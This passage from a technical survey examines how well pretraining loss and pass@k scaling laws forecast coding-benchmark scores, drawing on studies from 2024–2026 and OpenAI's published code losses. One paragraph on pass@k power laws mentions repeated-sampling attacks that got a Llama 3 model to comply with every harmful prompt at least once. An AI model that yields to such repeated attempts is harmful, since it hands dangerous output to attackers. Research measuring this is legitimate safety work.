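| 1.00 | 1.02 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 1.0 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6.0 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 1.2 | 1.3% |

In the middle row, a 2.7 percent error in the loss becomes a 12 percent error in the score. The score error in points is roughly the error in the loss times the slope of the curve, so it is largest where the score changes fastest.

Much of the error in a long-range loss forecast comes from estimating the irreducible loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of training runs for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, and the curves spread apart at larger scales.

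Poor tuning can also distort a scaling law for loss. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, the best losses did not follow a usable law. With 256 combinations, they followed an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Too little tuning therefore tends to inflate the losses of the smallest models most, which makes loss appear to fall more steeply with model size than it does.

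Even with a perfect loss forecast, the second curve has to extrapolate, because the target model has a lower loss than any model in the fit. The Python-trained models of Chen, Hui and colleagues provide a small test of this step. The forecasts below come from an exponential curve fitted to the four smallest models (0.5 to 1.6 billion parameters) and evaluated at the actual losses of the two largest.

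| Parameters | Loss | MBPP forecast | MBPP actual | HumanEval forecast | HumanEval actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 1.045 | 39.0% | 40.5% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| 4.4 billion | 1.021 | 41.5% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

The forecasts are too low for MBPP and too high for HumanEval, although the losses are the same. The standard errors of these scores are about 2.5 and 3 points, so noise could explain much of the difference. But the forecasts for the larger model miss by more than 4 points, even though it is less than three times the size of the largest model in the fit.

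### Loss on code and pass rates in 28 public models

A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it into fewer bits, so some researchers describe a low loss as good compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared compression of code with coding scores for 28 public base models. The models had 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and came from many developers, who used different tokenizers and training data.

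The researchers measured each model's loss in bits per character on 98 million characters of mostly Python code from GitHub. They used code from June to September 2023, the newest available, to limit overlap with the models' training data. They gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens, since a longer one would lower the loss without helping on short problems. To score the models, they had each one write one program per problem on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems.

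| Benchmark | Correlation with bits per character | Typical error of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.903 | 5.0 points |
| MBPP | −0.916 | 5.5 points |
| DS-1000 | −0.946 | 3.2 points |
| Average of the three | −0.937 | 4.0 points |

The correlation between bits per character and the average score is −0.937, so bits per character accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in the score. A straight line fitted to the published figures falls by 2.4 points for each additional 0.01 bits per character.

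In these figures, the model with the lower loss usually scores higher on code. This is true for 339 of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 models, or 90 percent. It is true less often when the models have similar losses. Among the nine models with losses between 0.251 and 0.285 bits per character, the model with the lower loss scores higher in only 18 of 36 pairs, the same as guessing. Among the nine models with the highest losses, which are more spread out, it scores higher in 31 of 36.

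Two pairs of models show how far scores can differ at nearly the same loss.

| Model | Bits per character | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | 0.255 | 33.5% | 43.0% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.256 | 49.4% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 0.316 | 32.9% | 46.2% | 16.8% | 32.0% |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.320 | 25.0% | 23.2% | 13.8% | 20.7% |

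Each pair differs by about 11 points on average. DeepSeek-Coder scores twice as high as Falcon on MBPP but only 3 points higher on DS-1000. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained its coding models on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but they had no reliable way to check.

The text used to measure loss has to match the task. Loss on web pages predicted scores on general-knowledge questions much better than loss on GitHub code did. For math word problems that models solved by writing Python, loss on a mixture of mathematics papers and Python code predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

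### A line or a curve?

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer coding models and found no clear relationship at first. They thought this was partly because base models often do badly on benchmarks for reasons unrelated to programming. Some leave a placeholder such as "todo" where the code should be, or format an answer so that the test software can't find it. The software extracted nothing from 136 of the answers that StarCoder2 with 3 billion parameters gave on MBPP+.

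To reduce this problem, the researchers briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples in the formats used by the benchmarks. They chose examples they believed the models had already trained on, so that this brief training would teach little new programming. StarCoder2's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. The researchers then combined scores across several programming languages for writing, repairing and explaining code and predicting what it does.

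The logarithm of this combined score fell linearly as bits per character rose (correlation −0.956). The score therefore follows an exponential curve, like the one Gadre and colleagues used but approaching zero at high loss. Over a narrow range, an exponential curve is hard to tell from a straight line, which may be why Huang and colleagues found a line. Their line can't hold beyond about 0.42 bits per character, where it reaches a score of zero.

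Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the exponential curve and 0.115 for a straight line. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second may be an error in the score itself.

The fit was clearly worse for individual kinds of task than for all of them combined. The repair tasks were few and difficult, so their scores were noisy. Python scores followed loss on Python well, but scores on SQL, a database language, followed loss on SQL poorly. On one multilingual benchmark, some Qwen models scored in single digits because they kept writing meaningless text after their answers. The researchers conclude that their fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from loss.

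Both studies describe models that already existed, and neither held out the strongest models to test a forecast.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

Gadre and colleagues tested forecasts, but not on code generation. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web and other text. Their main score was the average error on 17 tasks, mostly questions about language, facts and common sense. They chose tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 percentage points above chance.

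The largest model used 20 times the compute of all the models in the fit combined. The table gives the relative error of the two-step forecasts for this model, both on the average and on four individual tasks.

| Training data | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
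| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The average was predictable even though the forecasts for some tasks were far off. If forecasts are too high on some tasks and too low on others, the errors partly cancel. A programming benchmark averages over many problems, but it counts as a single task here because they all call for the same kind of skill, so errors in forecasting it are less likely to cancel.

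The forecast of the average was also sensitive to which models were used to fit it. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit for the second curve, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. Loss was much easier to forecast. In a separate test, they fit the loss curve using about a tenth as much compute and predicted the same large model's loss to within 0.7 percent.

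In one of their results, models trained only on C4's English web pages had a loss on source code that often departed far from the fitted scaling law, although their loss on German text followed it well. So for a model trained on little code, even predicting code loss from compute may be unreliable.

### Choosing between sets of training data

Developers often want to know only which of several training sets will produce the best model. To study this choice, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. They measured decision accuracy for models with 1 billion parameters.

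Ranking the collections by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests correctly identified the better collection in about 80 percent of pairs. The researchers also tried eight versions of the two-step method, and none made better decisions for the same compute. A likely reason is that ranking needs only one model size, and an error that affects all the collections equally doesn't change their order. The two-step method needs at least three sizes for each collection, and small errors in 25 separate curves can change the order.

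Very small models get almost no programming problems right, so their pass rates cannot rank anything. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tested several continuous measures based on the probability of an answer:

- **Correct Prob** is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.
- **Total Prob** is the combined probability of all the answer options, right and wrong.
- **Margin** is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.
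- **Norm Correct Prob** is the correct answer's share of the total probability of all the options.

Correct Prob is the probability a model assigns to the reference answer. On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, Correct Prob and Total Prob led to better decisions from small models than accuracy or the other two measures did. Correct Prob is the natural choice for code because HumanEval and MBPP provide a correct program for each problem but no wrong ones.

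With continuous measures of this kind, decisions for HumanEval and MBPP were more than 80 percent accurate using 0.01 percent of the large model's compute, which is enough to train a model with only about 10 million parameters.

### When scores do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained and looked at all 46 tasks on which those models had scores. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved in the regular way that the two-step method assumes. The researchers sorted the behavior into six categories:

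| Category | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves smoothly and closely follows the fitted formula |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example falling and then rising |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large random variation |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises sharply |

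The 39 percent figure depends partly on what counts as regular. Lourie and colleagues class breakthroughs as irregular because they are hard to forecast from the flat part of the curve, even though an S-shaped curve can describe them afterwards. The figure also depends on how strong the models were. Gadre and colleagues had kept 29 of the 46 tasks out of their main average because no model with 154 million parameters scored far enough above chance. If a task is too hard for every model tested, scores will look noisy or trendless even if stronger models would improve steadily. A developer who has only small models would still struggle to forecast that improvement.

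The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues took models trained on C4 and on RedPajama and plotted their scores on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, against two measures of loss. The models and scores were the same in both charts. With loss measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached a given score at a higher loss, so RedPajama looked like the better training data. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, C4 looked better.

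Small differences in method also affected the trends. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in *DataDecide*, three followed visibly different trends there. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one set of models and improved smoothly in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in the *DataDecide* models only because those models covered a narrow range of losses.

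Lourie and colleagues trained no models and acknowledge that the two projects they relied on may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better methods of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable. Many of the tasks are multiple choice, unlike HumanEval and MBPP. The 39 percent figure is therefore a reason to check each coding benchmark separately, but it doesn't estimate how many would scale regularly.

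### One curve for each training corpus

These results are easier to reconcile if the curve from loss to score depends on the training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues showed in *LLMs on the line* (2025) that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. Du and colleagues had seen the same pattern in models of three sizes. The curve can change when the training data change.

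*Small-Scale Experiments* confirmed the pattern with models of up to 268 million parameters, all trained on educational web pages. On each task, models of different shapes and sizes fell along one curve, though some curves were noisy and not all rose steadily as loss fell. The six tasks were multiple choice, so the experiment did not test how well the models write code.

An invented example shows why the training data matter. Two developers each train a small, a medium and a large model, one using corpus A, which is 5 percent code, and the other using corpus B, which is 30 percent code. Both measure loss on the same text, which is 90 percent prose and 10 percent code, so overall loss is 0.9 times the loss on prose plus 0.1 times the loss on code. The pass rate is e^(−5(code loss − 0.6)), so it depends only on the loss on code.

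| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Overall loss | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 2.60 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 0.7% |
| A, medium | 2.40 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 1.8% |
| A, large | 2.20 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 5.0% |
| B, small | 2.65 | 1.15 | 2.50 | 6.4% |
| B, medium | 2.45 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 17.4% |
| B, large | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 47.2% |

Within each corpus, overall loss predicts the pass rate perfectly, and each 0.2-nat drop in loss multiplies the pass rate by 2.7. But at the same overall loss, a model trained on corpus B has a pass rate more than nine times that of a model trained on corpus A. A developer who fitted a curve to the corpus A models and applied it to the large corpus B model would forecast a pass rate of 5 percent, when the actual rate is 47 percent.

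Measuring loss on code alone would put all six models on one curve here, but code loss would mislead anyone forecasting a task that depends on prose. The large model from A and the small model from B have similar code losses, 1.20 and 1.15, but the model from A predicts prose far better. On a chart of reading-comprehension scores against code loss, corpus A would therefore look like much better training data. This may explain the CoQA result, since RedPajama contains code from GitHub and C4 has little.

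Real pass rates do not depend on code loss alone, since the pairs of public models with nearly equal losses score differently. Training on more worked solutions to short problems, for example, could raise HumanEval scores with little effect on the average loss over GitHub code.

When the corpus is fixed, loss is useful for choosing between architectures or training methods, because the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute should also reach the matching code score with the least compute, whatever that score is. Loss does not help a developer choose between corpora, and *Small-Scale Experiments* says that its method is unsuited to that purpose. Models with equal pretraining loss may also differ in coding ability after reinforcement learning.

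### Forecasting without a fixed formula

Two methods from 2026 are meant to recover information that a single average loss leaves out. One, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, is a neural network that Hu and colleagues trained on 144 *DataDecide* runs. It uses the first 20 percent of a new run to forecast the scores for the rest.

The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict score from loss. The researchers gave the curves the true future loss, which favored them by removing the error of predicting loss from compute. The network also ranked pairs of models correctly 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the curves. The curves' errors were about four times as large on model families absent from the training data as on new runs of familiar models.

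A version of the network given only the run's earlier scores, without any loss data, was more accurate than the S-curves on nine of the ten tests reported separately. This suggests that a run's early scores can predict its later scores better than its exact future loss does. Early scores are less useful for code, where they may all be near zero, and they cannot help a developer decide whether to start a run. The ten tests are all multiple choice, and they appear to make up the full set of 66 tasks if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts separately.

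Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, kept the S-curve but replaced the single loss with losses on more than 200 different texts:

score = C + A / (1 + e^(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B))

Each L is the loss on one text, and each k is a fitted weight. A curve for HumanEval can give a large weight to losses on code and a small one to losses on news, so it is more likely to hold for models trained on different data mixtures.

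The researchers collected 100 checkpoints from models of several sizes. For each of 14 benchmarks, they fitted a curve to 80 checkpoints and tested it on the other 20. They report low errors on all 14, including HumanEval and MBPP, but show the errors only in charts. Each curve has over 200 weights, enough to fit 80 checkpoints almost perfectly, so only the 20 held-out checkpoints test its predictions. These came from the same pool as the other 80, so the test does not show how well the curves predict the scores of a larger model.

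For the first step, Li and colleagues forecast loss from both model size and the mixture of training data. They had found that losses on different subjects fall at different rates as models grow. In one experiment, moving from a small model to a large one reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as moving from the small model to a medium one, and reduced the loss on general knowledge 4.3 times as much. The best mixture for a small model may therefore not be the best for a large one.

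They fitted this law to models that use up to 150 million parameters per token, then used it to choose the data for the last 20 billion training tokens of a model that uses 1.2 billion parameters per token. They compared this way of choosing the data with four others.

| Way of choosing the mixture | HumanEval | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human design, tested on the large model | 35.4% | 49.6% |
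| Best mixture for small models | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| Earlier law, DML | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| Earlier law, SODM | 42.1% | 52.6% |
| Capacity-aware law | 45.1% | 53.2% |

The model trained on the new law's mixture solved about 16 more HumanEval problems than the one trained on the human-designed mixture. But the mixture that worked best for small models did just as well on HumanEval, so the law's advantage over that mixture came from the other benchmarks. The experiment tests whether the method picks good training data, which a method can do even if its forecasts of the HumanEval score are several points off.

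## How the number of attempts changes what can be predicted

A pass@k score depends on both the model and k, the number of attempts, which researchers choose. Increasing k from 1 to 10,000 raises scores, but it also changes how steeply they improve with training compute, where the curve flattens and how far ahead forecasts stay accurate.

### One problem and a whole benchmark

Suppose a model's pass rate on a problem is 0.01, so k independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^k.

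| Attempts, k | All attempts fail | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

The chance of failure falls exponentially. Every 69 extra attempts halve it, however many the model has already made.

Whole benchmarks usually improve much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, a method called repeated sampling. For most models and tasks, the results roughly followed

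pass@k = exp(−a · k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants, so −log(pass@k) is a power law in k. The fits were less exact than those for pretraining loss.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" is for SWE-bench Lite, 300 software issues from SWE-bench that each require changes to only one file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. If the negative logarithm of the share solved falls as a power law in the number of attempts, DeepSeek's two scores give an exponent of 0.21 and predict 26.9 percent for five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6 percent. Making five attempts at every issue cost $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24 percent with one attempt at each, for a total of $39.

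Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but started at different points. If a small model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20 to 40 percent, a larger one also needs about ten times as many, but it reaches 20 percent with fewer attempts.

### Where the power law comes from

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how exponential curves for single problems could average out to a power law. They checked 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and found that −log(pass@k) fell exponentially on each one. The power law appeared only in the average, because a small fraction of the problems had extremely low pass rates and slowed improvement on the benchmark as a whole.

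For example, in a hypothetical benchmark, half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, a sixteenth have 0.0001 and the last sixteenth have 0.00001.

| Attempts, k | Share of problems still unsolved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% |
| 10 | 64.9% |
| 100 | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 8.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase roughly halves the share of problems left unsolved, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. At each stage, the model is solving the last problems in one group and has solved few in the next, harder group. After 100,000 attempts, no harder group remains, and the unsolved share falls exponentially.

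Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the share of problems with a pass rate below x is proportional to x^b when x is small. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1. When b is smaller, more problems are nearly impossible for the model, and pass@k improves more slowly as k grows.

The rule also explains why one Llama 3 model was an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful prompts, the results for this model improved faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked at least once within the allotted attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average improvement.

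*DecompRL* (2026) offers another interpretation of the power law in k, in which a problem has several kinds of difficulty and the greatest one determines how many attempts it takes. It shows that the power law matches a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. This interpretation would suit programming problems that are only as easy as their hardest step, but it doesn't test the formula.

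As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out, halving a failure rate that falls exponentially takes a fixed number of extra attempts, while halving one that falls as a power law takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. In the invented benchmark, each halving takes ten times as many attempts. If a model has no chance of solving some problems, they limit its success rate however many attempts it makes.

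### Three pretraining laws for pass@k

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* combines the number of attempts with the scale of pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because they knew of no other public family with enough sizes, saved checkpoints and published token counts. They tested the models on 128 problems from GSM8K, the set of math word problems, and 128 from MATH. Each model made at least 16,384 attempts per problem at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 900 million samples.

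They fitted three laws separately at each value of k:

- **Compute:** −log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α
- **Parameters and tokens:** −log(pass@k) = E + A / N^β + B / D^γ
- **Gold reference:** −log(pass@k) = E + A · (−log G)^κ

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the average probability that the model gives to the gold references. The constants differ between the laws and change with k. E is an irreducible term like the one in the loss formulas, but here it limits the pass rate.

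On GSM8K, the compute exponent α rose from 0.121 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000, and the irreducible term fell from about 2 to effectively zero by k = 100. With an exponent of 0.375 and no irreducible term, ten times the compute multiplies −log(pass@k) by 0.42. A model that solves half the problems within 10,000 attempts would solve 75 percent with ten times the compute and 88 percent with a hundred times.

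An irreducible term of 2 at k = 1 means that pass@1 could never exceed e^(−2), or 14 percent, however much compute a developer used. In tests by Brown and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 84 of 128 GSM8K problems on at least three quarters of its attempts, so the problems themselves can't impose this limit. The limit applies at most to the Pythia recipe, and even there the data do not determine it well. The law for parameters and tokens, fitted to the same scores, has an irreducible term of 3.87 at k = 1, which implies a limit of 2 percent.

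In theory, the two limits should be equal. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that choosing the best split between parameters and tokens turns the second law into the first, with the same E and with α = 1 / (1/β + 1/γ). If β and γ are both 0.5, α is 0.25. With those exponents, a model four times too large for its compute budget does only as well as an ideally sized model trained with 41 percent of the compute. The Pythia checkpoints did not follow the ideal split, and most came from partway through training, before the learning rate had finished falling. Either could distort a curve fitted to compute alone.

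On MATH, raising k to 10,000 increased the compute exponent to about 0.58 but left an irreducible term of about 0.45, which implies a limit of 64 percent. More attempts made the curve steeper on both benchmarks but removed the plateau on only one.

### How far the forecasts reached

The target of the backtests was the 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 2.16 × 10^22 operations. On GSM8K, forecasts based on compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half orders of magnitude at k = 10,000 attempts. Using parameters and tokens as separate inputs instead of compute gave a better fit to the existing models but not a much better forecast of the target.

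At k = 1 and k = 100, the error in these forecasts levelled off at around 10 percent of −log(pass@k), which can be a large error in the pass rate. If the true pass@1 is 2 percent, an error of 10 percent in the logarithm gives a forecast of 1.4 or 3.0 percent. When the pass rate is near 100 percent, even a large error in the logarithm changes the forecast little. If pass@10,000 is 98 percent, doubling −log(pass@k) lowers the forecast only to 96 percent.

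The gold-reference law was the most stable. On GSM8K, its fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Its forecasts were no better overall, with errors similar to those of the other laws, slightly smaller at low k and slightly larger at high k. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute exponent, and the researchers do not know why.

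The law also requires G for the target model. Once the model exists, measuring G takes little compute, because it needs one calculation per reference solution instead of thousands of attempts. Before training, a developer would have to forecast G, which again means using the two-step method, with its errors.

It is also unclear why G works so well, since a problem usually has a huge number of valid solutions and G measures only one of them. Averaging probabilities also gives most of the weight to the references to which the model assigns the highest probability. If two references have total losses of 20 and 50 nats, −log G is 20.7, and the exact size of the larger loss has almost no effect on it.

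### What would have to hold for code

GSM8K and MATH are mathematics benchmarks, and the study did not test programming. Its results would apply to code only if several conditions held.

The experiment would work only if the smaller models occasionally solved some problems. Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models they tested solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The experiment would therefore need easier problems or models trained on more code. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of the CodeContests problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

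The tests would also have to remain accurate over thousands of attempts. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some of those problems have several correct answers, but the tests accept only one. With enough attempts, a model may happen to produce that answer, so pass@k partly measures luck.

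In mathematics, a model can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, and a weak model with 10,000 attempts has many chances to do so. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K answers from a Llama 3 model and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90 percent of them, but they did not check the much weaker Pythia models. Lucky answers from those models could partly explain why the irreducible term disappeared. A program is much less likely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck, so the term might not disappear as quickly for code.

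Finally, the probability of the reference program would have to track the pass rate across models. Hu, Liu and colleagues found only a statistical relationship between the two on HumanEval, and different training data could change it. The effect of k on the compute exponent has better support, because Krajewski and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval using a single formula that includes both compute and k.

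### Estimating the curve with fewer attempts

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate pass@k at high k from far fewer attempts. But a small sample can contain no successes on a hard problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.5 percent of attempts has a 78 percent chance of failing all of its first 50, although its pass@1,000 is 99.3 percent.

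Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that pass rates across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and give the most attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. Using 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. The tests covered CodeContests as well as mathematics. Straight-line fits were inaccurate and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100 percent, but the formula given for those fits is a power law for pass@k itself. Brown and colleagues use a different law, which cannot predict a pass rate above 100 percent.

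*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem do not fully determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. Forecasts for these larger values of k therefore always depend on an assumption about the hard problems. Suppose each problem gets one attempt and half of the attempts succeed. Pass@2 is 75 percent if the model has a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem, but 50 percent if it always solves half the problems and never solves the others.

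Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduce the work by using results from other models. They borrow a method from human testing, in which each test taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty z:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

A model with an ability of 1 solves a question of difficulty 0 on 73 percent of attempts and one of difficulty 3 on 12 percent. With 100 models and 1,000 questions, the researchers estimate 1,100 numbers, one ability per model and one difficulty per question, instead of 100,000 pass rates. Once they know the difficulties from earlier models, they can estimate a new model's ability from a few questions. They can then calculate its pass rate on the rest and pass@k for any k.

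They first tried the method on 6,612 *DataDecide* checkpoints and ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using 50 questions from each benchmark to estimate ability. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The method chose between sets of training data as well as the best alternative on three benchmarks and better on four. It failed on the other three, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate strong models from weak ones.

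The pass@k experiment was much smaller, with 12 models and 120 questions from two mathematics and two general-knowledge benchmarks. Given 50 attempts per question, the method estimated the curves more accurately than the attempts alone did for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. But Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low pass rates, and those questions determine the curve at high k. The experiment also included no programming problems. To apply the method to a new coding benchmark, researchers would first need results from several existing models to establish how difficult its problems are.

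### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

A model can have a high pass@k and still write very unreliable code. The table compares two things a user might want from a model on a single problem.

| Pass rate on one attempt | At least one of 100 attempts passes | Ten attempts in a row all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Practically 0% |
| 50% | Practically 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |
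| 99% | Practically 100% | 90% |

The middle column barely distinguishes the four models, although the first writes 19 faulty programs for every working one. That error rate may be acceptable to someone with a thorough set of tests, because a computer can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes. A developer serving such users would want a forecast of pass@k at high k, whereas someone who uses the model's first program needs a forecast of pass@1.

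Without reliable tests, extra attempts can help very little. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which a Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The method that gained the most improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

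## Equal pretraining loss, unequal coding ability after further training

Most of the evidence so far concerns base models, or base models with a little fine-tuning. The models that programmers use go through a much longer second stage of training, which includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Pretraining loss is measured before that stage. For years outsiders could hardly check whether it still predicted coding ability afterwards, because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks of each other in November and December 2026.

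### OpenAI's losses on its own code

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for the company's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for one unreleased model. The losses were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, the same kind of text used in the 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* like this test because they know the code is not public, so a model cannot lower its loss by having memorized it.

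机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives most of the values in the table. The first two are approximate.

| Model | Loss of its base model (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
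| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Loss falls by 0.143 nats per token from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 100 tokens of code with average loss, that adds up to 14.3 nats, so the newer base model assigns the exact text about 1.6 million times the probability that the older one does. Both probabilities are still tiny, and they cover only one way of writing the code, so the pass rate could have changed by far less.

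Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. On this view, models gain new abilities as the loss falls, including some nobody has thought to test. He also argues that loss summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

Researchers can expect a model to gain abilities as its loss falls without knowing which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the loss axis. The remark is too sweeping if it covers every measurable score, since researchers have forecast GPT-4's loss and some of its pass rates, but it is fair about kinds of ability. In 2023,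 nobody could have worked out from a forecast loss of 0.76 what sort of software project a model with that loss could finish.

### The loss and the capability scores sped up at different times

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, analyzed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) excluded the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines to the remaining losses, joined at the date that best fit the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

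Growth in training compute alone is unlikely to explain the faster fall in loss after the break. If loss follows a power law with a floor and compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by less each year. Suppose the floor for this code is 0.5 and the loss starts at 0.9. The yearly fall of 0.022 before the break would then remove 5.5 percent of the reducible loss, and the fall of 0.156 after it would remove 39 percent. If compute had been tripling every year before the break, it would have to grow more than 10,000-fold a year afterwards to fit the same power law.

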